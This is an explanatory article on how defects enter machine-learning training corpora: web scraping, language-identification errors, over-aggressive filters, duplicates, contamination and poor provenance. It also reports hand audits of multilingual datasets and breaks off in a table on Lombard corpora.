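# Why defects in machine-learning training data are found late, and how teams come to abandon datasets

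## Training corpora and what can be wrong with them

A training corpus is the collection of text, images, audio or labelled examples from which a machine-learning model learns. It may be a spreadsheet of a few thousand patients or several trillion words of text from the web. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's output fits the examples. Programmers do not write out the resulting rules as they would in ordinary software, so nobody can proofread them, and mistakes in the examples can pass into the parameters unnoticed.

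Developers usually keep some of their data out of training. In a field guide for people who work with machine-learning datasets, Ciston (2025) compares training data to a study guide, validation data to practice tests, and test data to a final exam. Developers use validation data to compare designs while they are still changing them. Test results are informative only if the model has not been exposed to the questions before. A benchmark is a test that many teams use to compare their models.

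### Who makes, hosts and uses them

Much of the text in large corpora comes from Common Crawl, a foundation whose software visits web pages and stores copies for anyone to download. Data collected this way is called a web scrape. Common Crawl publishes a new archive roughly every month, and the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, about 420 terabytes. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) lists corpora that other groups have built from Common Crawl, including C4, The Pile, Dolma and FineWeb. It also traces the web portions of the training data for the GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM models to Common Crawl. The groups compete mainly on how they filter the data, so a fault in Common Crawl, or in a filter that several groups copy, can turn up in models from otherwise unrelated companies.

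At the other end of the scale a single person can make a dataset and put it online in an afternoon. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and data, had 810,087 dataset repositories on 3 February 2026 by the count in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026), and passed a million in May, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, hosts datasets that its users upload and awards badges and rankings to those whose uploads prove popular. These sites store the data; they do not vouch for it. A Kaggle spokesperson, in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, said the company relies on its community to report where data came from. (Retraction Watch is a news site that covers withdrawn research papers.)

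The people who train models on these datasets work in companies, in universities, in hospitals and at home, and many never deal with whoever collected the data.

### From the crawl to the model

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they built an English corpus at the Chinese company Meituan. They extracted the main text of each page from twelve years of Common Crawl archives, leaving out headers, footers and advertisements. They then used language identification software, which guesses what language a text is in, to keep the pages that looked English.

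The team then applied a series of filters, which are automatic rules or models that keep some items and drop others. Removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion. Rules about the shape of the text, such as its length and its share of symbols, left 34.2 billion. A small model that scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety left 23.2 billion, about one in eight of the original documents. The team then removed near-copies and sampled from the rest, favouring the documents with the highest scores, and ended with two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

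A person reading one document a second would need almost six thousand years to read the starting collection, so Li and colleagues tested their rules on samples, partly with a model and partly by hand.

Corpora with labels need a further step, in which people or models mark up each example, such as by labelling a photograph as showing a stroke or a line in a road scan as a lane marking. The model is then trained, tested, deployed for use by people who had no part in building it, and monitored. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners, most of them in the car industry, and heard that teams own single sources, models or checks while nobody owns the whole process. A fault can therefore pass through several stages that each look correct. Researchers use the term "data cascade" for the harm that may spread from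 an early data problem.

The dataset's makers may also share it separately from the model, other people may merge it into larger collections, and someone may eventually try to withdraw it from circulation.

### Fit for what?

Wang and Strong (1996) argued in *Beyond accuracy* that good data must be more than free of errors. They defined high-quality data as data "fit for use by data consumers", meaning the people who rely on it, and surveyed such people to learn what mattered to them. A first survey produced 179 attributes of good data, and in a second, 355 business-school alumni rated 118 attributes for importance. Accuracy and correctness ranked highest, but respondents placed 99 of the 118 in the important half of the scale, including many that did not concern errors. One of the paper's examples is a New York bank whose credit-risk database was only 60 percent complete, so anyone using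 it had to double-check, however accurate the entries were.

By this definition, the same data can suit one purpose and not another. Paris studies how persistently the crawler returned to the same pages, so repeated captures are the evidence. Li and colleagues train a language model on the same archives, and for them the repeats are waste. Invented patient records are harmless to a student practising code but useless or harmful to a doctor. Kaggle's spokesperson made a similar distinction to Retraction Watch, saying that synthetic datasets on the site are for benchmarking and development and that researchers should not treat them as primary evidence in medicine.

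Filters are also designed for a purpose. One common rule removes any page on which letters make up less than 80 percent of the characters. It is a sensible way to remove garbled text, but it also removes pages full of equations. Li and colleagues wanted to keep the mathematics, so they lowered the threshold to 26 percent and loosened or dropped several other rules. Their revised rules kept 87 percent of their 39.1 billion documents, whereas the original rules would have kept 12.7 billion, about a third.

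A defect is therefore any property of the data that makes it unfit for its intended use. Under this definition, nobody can certify a dataset as good in general. It is also hard to say in advance what would count as a defect in the corpus of a general-purpose language model, because its builders intend the model for almost everything. But data quality does not depend entirely on the use. Wang and Strong distinguish intrinsic quality, which data has in its own right, from contextual quality, which depends on the task. Several of the defects below would spoil a corpus for nearly any purpose.

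### The main kinds of defect

The most obvious defect is content that does not belong in the corpus, such as text in the wrong language or strings that are hardly language at all. Web pages surround what a person wrote with menus, buttons and repeated notices. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports extracting text again from Common Crawl's raw pages because the ready-made text files still contain menu residue and other boilerplate.

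False labels are harder to spot, since each item looks fine by itself. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and the doctoral student Alexander Gibson ran reverse image searches on a Kaggle folder of supposed stroke patients. Many of the photographs showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause, and a published paper had used the folder to train a stroke detector. Even a careful team can miss false labels. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that when an annotator puts a lane marking in the wrong place in a laser scan of a road, the checking script cannot catch it, and the team has too many scans to look at each one.

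Duplicates give some texts more weight than anyone chose to give them, and make a model more likely to memorise passages word for word. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a family of small language models, pooled several corpora and found that removing duplicates took out 11.6 percent of the tokens. Most of the removed text was shared by corpora derived from Common Crawl. Li and colleagues also found near-duplicates, in clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that shared a template and differed only in the figures, such as tax calculators for different places.

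Contamination, or overlap between training and test data, can make benchmark scores unreliable. If a crawler copies a web page that contains a benchmark question and its answer, a model trained on that page can answer from memory, and its score no longer measures skill. The MobileLLM-R2 team, which used benchmark results to choose its training data, notes that contamination would bias that choice as well. An inflated score also removes the most obvious reason to re-examine the corpus.

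Some data may be correct but unusable because nobody can verify it. Provenance is the record of where data came from and how people changed it, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the provenance of language models' training text as often "complex, layered, and opaque". Small datasets can have equally poor provenance. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues examined two Kaggle tables, on stroke and diabetes, that researchers had used widely for clinical prediction models. The tables scored 0 out of 9 for provenance on a standard checklist for such models, according to QUT (2026), Gibson's university. A datasheet is a structured document meant to fill this gap by stating how a dataset was made and what uses it suits.

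Last, a corpus may contain material that its makers had no right to collect or that is illegal for anyone to possess. Barnett matched four photographs in a Kaggle set of facial paralysis images to an article in a Canadian dental journal. Several appear to show a minor, and Barnett told Retraction Watch that the girl's consent covered only the article (*Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, 2026). In a far graver case, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material in AI training data in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026).

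Defects also tend to occur together. The stroke folder that Barnett and Gibson examined had false labels, pictures of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, and multiple copies of the same images, although it was described as showing 1,024 "different patients".

### Finding a defect, and giving up a dataset

Amazon automatically scanned its training data for matches to a database of known abuse images and removed what it found before training, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). This is proactive checking, a deliberate search for defects before anyone uses or releases the data. Its limits depend on the method the team picks, and a scan of this type can find only images that are already in the database.

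Reactive discovery happens when something goes wrong later, such as a model failure or a complaint, or when somebody happens to look at the data. Gibson was searching for data for a doctoral thesis, came upon the stroke and diabetes tables and wondered where they came from. This check was early for Gibson, who had built nothing on the tables, but late for the field, because 124 published papers were already based on them. An audit, a systematic inspection to measure a dataset's defects, can also come early or late. The best evidence on how bad public corpora are comes from audits that people did by hand after release.

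A team that knows about a defect can repair the data, accept the problem or stop using the dataset. A team discards a dataset when it decides to stop using all or part of it, which protects only that team's models and may leave no public trace. Withdrawing a dataset means removing it from distribution, which either its makers or its host can do. Deprecating it means announcing that people should no longer use it, and why. Kaggle withdrew the facial paralysis images in July 2026 without deprecating them. The page now returns an error, with no explanation for people who had already downloaded the files.

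Gibson thought basic checks would have exposed the clinical tables at once. Ciston points out that machine-learning datasets are often far too large for anyone to check in full, but even in a corpus of billions of documents, a small random sample can reveal common defects. If one document in ten is defective, a sample of thirty will miss the problem only about 4 percent of the time, and thirty documents take less than an hour to read. If the defect affects one document in ten thousand, the same sample will almost always miss it, and the team needs software. Since an early look for common defects takes so little time, it is puzzling that so many teams skip it and learn what was wrong with the data only after building on it. This raises the questions of why they do so and what then becomes of the project, the dataset, and the next team to download it. The evidence on these questions is uneven.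 Researchers have counted defects in public corpora directly, but most of what they know about teams abandoning data comes from interviews about applied projects, and much less comes from the people who build web-scale corpora.

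## How scraping and automatic filters let bad data in

Most defects enter a web-scale corpus while software is assembling it, at steps where nobody reads the text. Most projects go through much the same steps as the Meituan team did: crawling, extracting text, identifying its language, applying quality rules and removing copies, though the order varies a little. Teams that want data for machine translation then pair sentences with their translations.

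### Crawling and text extraction

A crawler starts from a list of web addresses and returns the code of each page, usually without a language label. What it collects depends on who publishes on the web and where. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, an English corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They estimated that 51 percent of its pages came from servers in the United States. India, which has the world's second-largest English-speaking population, supplied 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States. Many sites rent servers abroad, so the real gap may be smaller.

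Text extraction turns a page's code into plain text. The crude method strips out the code and keeps every word, including menus. Trafilatura, a widely used tool, uses rules of thumb to guess which parts are the main content. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) compares the two on Portuguese pages and reports about 100 billion tokens per crawl from the crude method and 45 billion from Trafilatura. The difference is presumably mostly clutter, but token counts don't measure how much real text Trafilatura also removed.

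Some clutter survives even careful extraction. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, extracted with Trafilatura after extensive tuning. Native or fluent speakers who read random samples found stray navigation text, run-together headings or cut-off passages in at most 3 percent of German documents but roughly half of Japanese ones. The readers had loose instructions, so part of that gap may come from differences in how they judged the text.

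### Guessing the language

Most large projects sort pages by language with a type of classifier called fastText, because it is fast enough for billions of pages. It breaks a text into words and short runs of letters, looks up a list of numbers for each piece, adds the lists together, and outputs the language that best fits the total, along with a confidence score.

The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of languages. A page in a language not on the list either gets the label of one that is or, if the score is low enough, is dropped. Broken code and garbled text get language labels in the same way. *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) describes another weakness in fastText, which saves memory by mapping all possible letter sequences to a limited number of slots. A sequence that never occurred in training therefore shares a slot with one that did, so text in an entirely unfamiliar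 script can get a confident label.

Mistakes like these affect a small share of pages, but they do a lot of damage because, for most languages, the correct pages make up a far smaller share.

### The base-rate problem

Precision is the share of kept pages that are right, and recall is the share of right pages that the classifier keeps. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of pages in other languages that wrongly receive the target label. If a share *p* of all pages is in the target language and recall is *r*, the classifier keeps a share *pr* of all pages correctly and a share (1 − *p*)*f* by mistake. So:

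precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a crawl of a billion pages contains 10,000 in the target language, a classifier with a recall of 0.9 will find 9,000 of them. If it also mislabels one in ten thousand of the other pages, a false-positive rate of 0.0001, it will let in about 100,000 pages in other languages. The resulting corpus will have about 109,000 pages, and about 8 percent of them will be in the target language.

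On a balanced test set, where half the pages are in the target language, the same classifier has a precision of 99.99 percent. That figure would carry over to the web only if half of all web pages were in that language. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, with 10,000 target pages among 100 billion and the same false-positive rate. Even at 99 percent recall, less than a tenth of a percent of the pages the classifier selects would be in the right language.

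Even perfect recall, finding all 10,000 pages in the worked example, would raise precision only from 8 to 9 percent. Reaching 90 percent would require cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about one in a million. Several older projects instead raised *p* before classifying anything, by crawling only sites or national domains where the language is common.

The formula is also optimistic because it spreads errors evenly over all pages in other languages. In practice, errors cluster in closely related languages. English pages are much more likely than Japanese ones to be misclassified as Nigerian Pidgin, and much of the web is in English. *p* is also uncertain, because the usual estimates of how much of the web is in each language come from the same imperfect classifiers.

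### A thousand-language crawl in 2020

Caswell and colleagues at Google ran into these problems with classifiers they trained to identify up to 1,629 languages. The largest had a median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98 percent on held-out text. To study the classifiers' errors, they ran a 224-language version over about 100 billion documents, kept only sentences whose label matched that of the whole document, and removed duplicates. Speakers of the language in question, or of a closely related one, then read samples of 100 to 1,000 sentences.

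For many lower-resource languages, only about 5 percent of the sentences were in the right language. For Zhuang, spoken in southern China, it was 1 percent. For Divehi, spoken in the Maldives and written in its own script, it was 99 percent. Cherokee also has its own script, but people on the internet use its letters to decorate English words, and only 16 percent of the sentences labeled Cherokee were in Cherokee.

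The errors followed patterns that differed from one language to the next:

- **Noise.** Each rare language tended to attract a particular kind of rubbish. The Varhadi corpus filled up with badly decoded PDFs, Fula with web addresses and Ilocano with garbled JavaScript.
- **Unlucky letter runs.** Half of the Oromo corpus was English containing the word "essay" at least three times, because several of its letter runs are very common in Oromo. Advertisements for essay-writing services presumably did much of the damage.
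- **Spaced-out letters.** Most of the "Chechen" text was Russian typed l i k e t h i s, which breaks up the letter runs that the classifier relies on.
- **Relatives on the list.** Nigerian Pidgin suffered from English in this way, and Swiss German from a commoner relative too.
- **Relatives off the list.** Most of the "Uyghur" text was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The training data had those two languages only in Cyrillic.

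The team tried three remedies. One dropped a sentence if fewer than a fifth of its words appeared in a curated vocabulary of the language. Another kept only sentences with at least one distinctive word, such as "wetin", which is common in Nigerian Pidgin and absent from English. The third was a larger neural classifier trained on both the noisy crawl and clean text. Median precision rose from 5.5 percent to 52.5 percent with the vocabulary filter, 47.5 percent with the distinctive-word filter and 71.2 percent with the neural classifier.

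No single method worked best for every language. Filtering by distinctive words raised Oromo from 5 to 80 percent, while the neural model raised it only to 33 percent. For Bhojpuri, the word filter made no difference and the neural model reached 83 percent. No method worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole, which is related to Portuguese, a common language. A team working with a thousand languages would therefore need speakers of each one to find out which filter to use, and for many languages it has no speakers.

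### Language identifiers in 2025 and 2026

Classifiers have improved in the six years since these results, but they still often mislabel the language of web text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used classifiers on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, marked up by volunteers, mostly language researchers, in their own languages. Most of the classifiers had an average F1 in the 60s, even counting only the languages each one covers. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines, though the two sets contain different languages.

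Existing classifiers had picked the pages shown to the volunteers, so the test left out any text that all of those classifiers miss. The team also tried four of OpenAI's general-purpose models. The best, GPT-5, came close to GlotLID on 76 well-supported languages but fell far behind on African ones, with an F1 of 67 against GlotLID's 91. Stronger models have come out since, but running one over billions of pages would cost vastly more than running fastText.

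*AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) reports better scores for the 25 African languages in the same web test. GlotLID scored 94, and the paper's own best model scored 97. GlotLID's score may be inflated, because about 7 percent of the test sentences overlapped with its training data. Even if the 94 is accurate, GlotLID's false-positive rate on that test was 0.0003, three times the rate in the worked example.

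Published rates can be used in that example, with recall held at 0.9 and 10,000 target pages in a billion. UniLID, a newer method from *What Language is This?* (2026), produced about a quarter fewer false positives than fastText on GlotLID's test data.

| Classifier and test | False-positive rate | Wrong pages kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID on its own test data (Kargaran and colleagues) | 0.000003 | 3,000 | 75% |
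| UniLID on GlotLID's test data (*What Language is This?*) | 0.00002 | 20,000 | 31% |
| GlotLID on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Kargaran and colleagues) | 0.0003 | 300,000 | 3% |
| GlotLID on African web text (Kwon and colleagues) | 0.0003 | 300,000 | 3% |

The last column is a rough illustration, because the rates are averages over many languages and the tests do not have the web's mix of languages. Still, the first and third rows describe the same classifier, and its false-positive rate was a hundred times higher on test text that did not resemble its training text.

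Language classifiers still lack labels for some languages and scripts. Readers of the HPLT 3.0 samples found that 66 to 75 percent of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, although for most other languages the figure was a few percent or less. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, traced the error to the classifier, which had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic script but none for Serbian in Latin script, which Serbs also use. They also describe "trash bin" languages, whose labels are given to text that fits no other label. In HPLT 3.0 this was Ligurian, a regional language of Italy.

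The new version of the classifier has a label for Latin-script Serbian and another for text that is not language. The team also tried keeping a page only when two classifiers agree on its label. This raised precision on three regional languages of Italy to 98.5 percent but discarded 45 percent of the Venetian samples. On a set of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter accounts, the two classifiers never agreed, so the rule would have discarded everything. The next HPLT release still uses the rule because it gave the fewest false positives on the broad tests.

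### Filters that remove good text

Once a page has a language label, automatic rules filter it for quality. The share of pages removed depends heavily on the rules. Almeida and colleagues ran two well-known sets of rules over the same Portuguese documents. One removed 20 percent and the other, adapted from C4, removed 43 percent.

C4's original rules dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and documents with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped every document containing any word from a blocklist of "bad" words, which was first drawn up to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist to see what it had removed.

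The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8 percent, but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest, as one would expect when a single word can trigger removal. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

Using a model that estimates dialect, Dodge and colleagues also found that the blocklist removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets and census data, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the model's errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists at all.

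Over-filtering is harder to notice than bad text because a reader of the finished corpus sees only the text that was kept. Dodge and colleagues could measure it because they also had the unfiltered version, which few corpora included.

The audit also found unexpected text in C4. Google's patent site was the largest single source by tokens, and another 34 million tokens came from US military websites. The team also searched C4 for exact matches with the test questions and answers of common benchmarks. It found 15 percent of the reference summaries from one summarisation test, which a model could learn to copy. C4 also contained more than half of the sentences from a test of whether a sentence answers a question, because the test's makers had taken them from Wikipedia. Those sentences appeared without the test's answers, so this does less harm.

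Filters meant to prevent such overlap can fail too. OpenAI found out only after training GPT-3 that a bug in its filter had let some test data through. Retraining would have cost too much, so the company estimated the effect on the model's scores.

### Text that machines wrote

Google's patent site uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, although some applicants may have supplied their own translations. Older patents had first been converted from scanned pages to text by software that misspells and drops words. The resulting text still passes most filters, because they check only for long documents, full sentences and closing punctuation.

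Bots write some encyclopedia stubs by filling a template from a table, and these get through for the same reason. Caswell and colleagues noticed that some of their own training text, especially from Wikipedia, was full of such templated sentences, many built from census data. A few thousand near-identical village entries make little difference in English, but in a small language they can outweigh the text people wrote. A classifier trained on them learns the template's odd mix of words as if it were typical of the language.

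People are not much better at identifying unnatural text. The HPLT readers had a category for it, which covered obvious machine translation and lists of search keywords. One reader of Czech put 34 percent of documents in that category, and another put 1 percent.

### Copies and translated pairs

Most projects remove copies with MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few words and reduces these to a short fingerprint. The software then groups documents whose fingerprints largely match and keeps one from each group. Almeida and colleagues removed 40 percent of their pages at this step, comparing pages only within the same crawl.

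Removing copies can also make a corpus worse, because a page with many copies may be a popular article, while a page that appears only once may be gibberish. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, checked how often their quality rules rejected documents with different numbers of copies. In most languages they examined, the rules rejected both pages that appeared once and the most heavily copied pages more often than those in between. Keeping one copy of every page therefore increases the share of the corpus made up of low-quality pages that appeared only once.

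Translation systems are trained on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. To find these pairs, software takes pages in two languages, converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matches the sentences whose lists are closest. Some of the resulting pairs cover the same subject but aren't translations of each other. Others include a sentence whose language was misidentified before the matching began. If 90 percent of the sentences on each side are in the right language, and the errors are independent, at most 81 percent of the pairs can be correct. Hand checks of CCAligned, a public collection of paired web pages, later found many errors of both kinds.

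### What a recent pipeline does better

FineWeb2, which Hugging Face and its partners first released in 2024, covers 1,868 language-script pairs from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Older multilingual corpora mostly applied one set of rules to every language. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues set the rules separately for each language, using formulas that need no human judgement.

The minimum confidence score for a language label is the median score for that language minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For Swahili, the best cut-off was around 0.3, which meant rejecting almost 65 percent of the pages that the classifier had labelled as Swahili. The team set other thresholds by comparison with reference text, such as the language's Wikipedia. But some Wikipedias contained so much English that the automatically generated lists of common words were partly English, and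 the team had to correct for it.

To decide whether to keep each processing step, the FineWeb2 team trained two otherwise identical small models in each of nine test languages, one on data with the step and one on data without it, and compared their scores. It then tried the finished pipeline on five more languages. In eleven of the fourteen, FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora, although corpora that specialists had built by hand for one language sometimes did even better.

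For the rarest languages, the team revived Caswell and colleagues' idea of distinctive words. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than a tenth of the documents contained none of the language's distinctive words. The team dropped these documents but, to avoid removing too much, kept those whose web address pointed to the language, for instance through a country domain. It also published the corpus from before it applied the quality rules, so that anyone can repeat Dodge and colleagues' comparison.

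In 70 percent of the language collections, more than half the documents still come from sites devoted to the Bible or Wikipedia. Training small models works as a check only in languages with good tests. Most low-resource languages have none, so somebody has to read the text. Penedo and colleagues checked the distinctive-word filter by hand in three languages and found that it raised precision by almost 30 percent in some of them.

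## What hand checks of released datasets found

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read samples of five multilingual corpora that other teams were already using to train language models and translation systems. The makers of those corpora had mostly judged them by the scores of models trained on them. Nobody had checked the text sentence by sentence, except for several languages in an early version of one corpus.

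OSCAR and mC4 contain running text from Common Crawl, and mC4 is the multilingual counterpart of C4. The other three contain sentence pairs for training translation systems. The pairs in CCAligned come from Common Crawl, those in ParaCrawl from selected websites and those in WikiMatrix from Wikipedia.

### How the volunteers rated the text

The team drew 100 random lines for each language it audited, or every line if there were fewer. A line could be as short as a single word or as long as a short paragraph. One volunteer rated each line. Text counted as correct if it was a natural sentence, a short phrase or even boilerplate, such as a reference number with its translation. The error codes covered text in the wrong language, text that was not language at all and, in the paired corpora, two sentences in the right languages that did not mean the same thing. The volunteers also flagged offensive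 and pornographic text.

Kreutzer and colleagues told the raters to be lenient. A translation passed if it got most of the meaning across, so they meant the shares of correct text as upper bounds. An English speaker needed less than two minutes to rate 100 clean English sentences, while well-formed text in an unfamiliar language could take two hours.

Of the 205 language samples, 15 did not contain a single correct sentence, and in 87 less than half of the text was correct.

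| Corpus | Languages audited | Correct, counting languages equally | Correct, counting sentences equally | Languages under 50% correct | Languages with nothing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29.3% | 53.5% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76.1% | 83.0% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 23.7% | 50.6% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72.4% | 92.7% | 9 | 0 |

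In CCAligned, an average of 31 percent of each language's lines were not language. The corpus has 5.6 million pairs for Arabic in Latin letters, but none of the sampled pairs were correct. Larger languages tended to have better text in all five corpora, with many exceptions. For example, only 13 percent of CCAligned's 6.6 million Tagalog pairs were correct. In 11 of CCAligned's languages, more than a tenth of the sampled lines were pornographic.

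In WikiMatrix, about two-thirds of the sampled pairs were in the right languages but differed in meaning, probably because Wikipedia articles on the same subject in two languages are seldom translations of each other. One pair combined an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A system trained on such pairs may learn to produce fluent translations with the wrong facts.

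In mC4, much of the "Shona" text was Kinyarwanda, a related language that the classifier had no label for. Much of the "Hawaiian" text was Twi, an unrelated language spoken in Ghana.

### Labels that were wrong for a whole language

The team also checked the short codes that tell users which language a file contains, and for this it added JW300, a corpus crawled from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, jw.org. Of JW300's 417 language codes, 48 were for sign languages, but the files held written text, mostly in English or Spanish. The file meant to pair English with Zambian Sign Language paired English sentences with copies of themselves. This likely happened because the crawled pages had embedded videos with sign language interpretation.

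OSCAR's file for Tosk Albanian contained Alemannic, a group of German dialects, because the Alemannic Wikipedia uses the language code for Tosk Albanian. fastText makes the same mistake, as does any other tool that learns languages from Wikipedia without correcting for this. Kreutzer and colleagues counted 83 nonstandard or wrong codes across the six corpora. Someone has to open the files to find errors like these, but doesn't need to know Albanian or a sign language.

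### How well non-speakers did

Some volunteers rated languages they did not speak. They used dictionaries, looked for numbers that differed between the two sentences in a translation pair, and searched the web for whole sentences, since the source page often names its language. To check how reliable these ratings were, the team had non-speakers rate some samples that speakers had already rated.

For ten languages in CCAligned, people who didn't speak the language agreed with speakers on whether a line was correct 79 percent of the time on average. In OSCAR, which has no translations to judge, they agreed 98 percent of the time, even on the exact rating code. Kreutzer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people can rate data well without knowing the language well.

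The figures for single languages support a narrower claim, that a non-speaker can recognise a worthless corpus but may misjudge a mediocre one by a wide margin. Agreement on Bambara, a West African language, was 96 percent, but only 6 percent of the lines were correct, so a rater who rejected everything would have scored about 94 percent. The Spanish result is more impressive, with 91 percent agreement on a sample that was 58 percent correct. Agreement on Turkish was only 64 percent.

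### Why nobody had noticed

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the silence partly to averaging. Suppose a corpus covers *k* languages, with *n*ᵢ sentences in language *i*, of which a share *c*ᵢ is correct. The two averages in the table are:

per sentence = Σ *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ

per language = (1/*k*) Σ *c*ᵢ

If a corpus has 99 million perfect English sentences and 100,000 worthless sentences in each of ten small languages, it is 99 percent correct averaged over sentences but 9 percent correct averaged over languages. The per-sentence figure describes the text a model will mostly be trained on. The per-language figure is closer to what a team will get if it downloads the file for one language, and the teams most likely to depend on such a file work on languages with little other text.

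The text in mC4 is 92.7 percent correct when averaged over sentences, but 72.4 percent correct when averaged over languages. Much of the gap arises because eight large languages, all with nearly perfect text, make up more than 63 percent of the corpus. Anyone who opened it at random would probably have seen good text.

The builders also tuned and tested their methods mainly on large languages. WikiMatrix's makers set their matching threshold using four language pairs drawn from English, German, French and Czech. OSCAR's makers trained test models in five languages. The smallest of these were national languages or, like Catalan, had plenty of text. The methods could therefore fail completely on a low-resource language without affecting any score the builders looked at.

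Averaging doesn't explain everything, though, because CCAligned and WikiMatrix were only about half correct even per sentence. CCAligned's makers had asked people to check six languages and reported precision above 90 percent, but those people judged whether whole documents matched. The volunteers who later read sentence pairs found 62 percent correct in German and 57 percent in Chinese, two of those six languages. CCAligned's makers also trained translation systems on it, which compared favourably with systems trained on WikiMatrix and ParaCrawl. That comparison tested which corpus was more useful for training, but not how noisy any of them was.

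Kreutzer and colleagues add that researchers who got poor results with one of these corpora may not have published them. They also warn of "representation washing", in which a long list of languages gives the impression that the field already serves them.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Kreutzer and colleagues examined whether running a better language classifier over a finished corpus would fix it. They tested this on CCAligned, treating the volunteers' ratings as correct. CLD3, the classifier used to build mC4, had an average precision of only 40.6 percent.

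They then trained a neural classifier like the one Caswell's team had used on its thousand-language crawl, and kept a pair only if both sides appeared to be in the right language. In corpora that had been less than half correct, median precision rose from 13.8 to 43.9 percent, but the filter also threw away 77.5 percent of the good sentences. Precision rose from 8 to 80 percent for Lingala, spoken in Central Africa, and from 2 to 33 percent for Oromo. Each had started with about 22,000 pairs, and the filter left about 3,000 in Lingala and 1,000 in Oromo, probably too few to build a translation system.

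This is the base-rate problem again, at a stage where little good text is left. A language filter also cannot remove mismatched pairs whose two sides are in the right languages. Averaged over languages, such pairs made up 29 percent of CCAligned and 68 percent of WikiMatrix.

The defects seem to affect the quality of models trained on the data. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their ratings with the scores of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct text, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. This evidence is only suggestive, because 21 languages is a small sample and large languages differ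 from small ones in other ways too.

### Which languages the counts describe

The team chose to audit at least the ten smallest languages in each corpus, then added languages for which it had speakers, so the 87 bad samples out of 205 do not mean that 42 percent of all the languages in these corpora are bad. The volunteers covered between a quarter and just over half of each corpus's languages, but at most 0.002 percent of its sentences. A sample of 100 lines estimates a language's share of correct text only to within about ten percentage points either way.

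Neither average reflects how many people use a language. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, and 5 percent of its CCAligned text was correct. Averaging over languages gives that result the same weight as one for Silesian, which has far fewer speakers. The Javanese result barely affects the average over sentences, because Javanese supplies only 1.5 million of CCAligned's 907 million pairs. An average weighted by speakers would probably be a better measure of who is harmed, but Kreutzer and colleagues did not calculate one.

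### Lombard, five years later

Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, repeated the exercise on newer corpora for one language, Lombard, which has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland and no single agreed spelling. A native speaker from the Brescia area rated 100 examples from each corpus, using the same codes as the 2021 volunteers. Signoroni and Rychlý counted only natural sentences and short phrases as usable, and counted boilerplate separately.

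| Corpus | How its makers got the text | Size (examples) | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English pairs | Web scrape | 8,725,803 | 1% |
| HPLT 3.0 | Web scrape | 1,608,399 | 12% |
| Glot500 | Web scrape | 342,156 | 45% |
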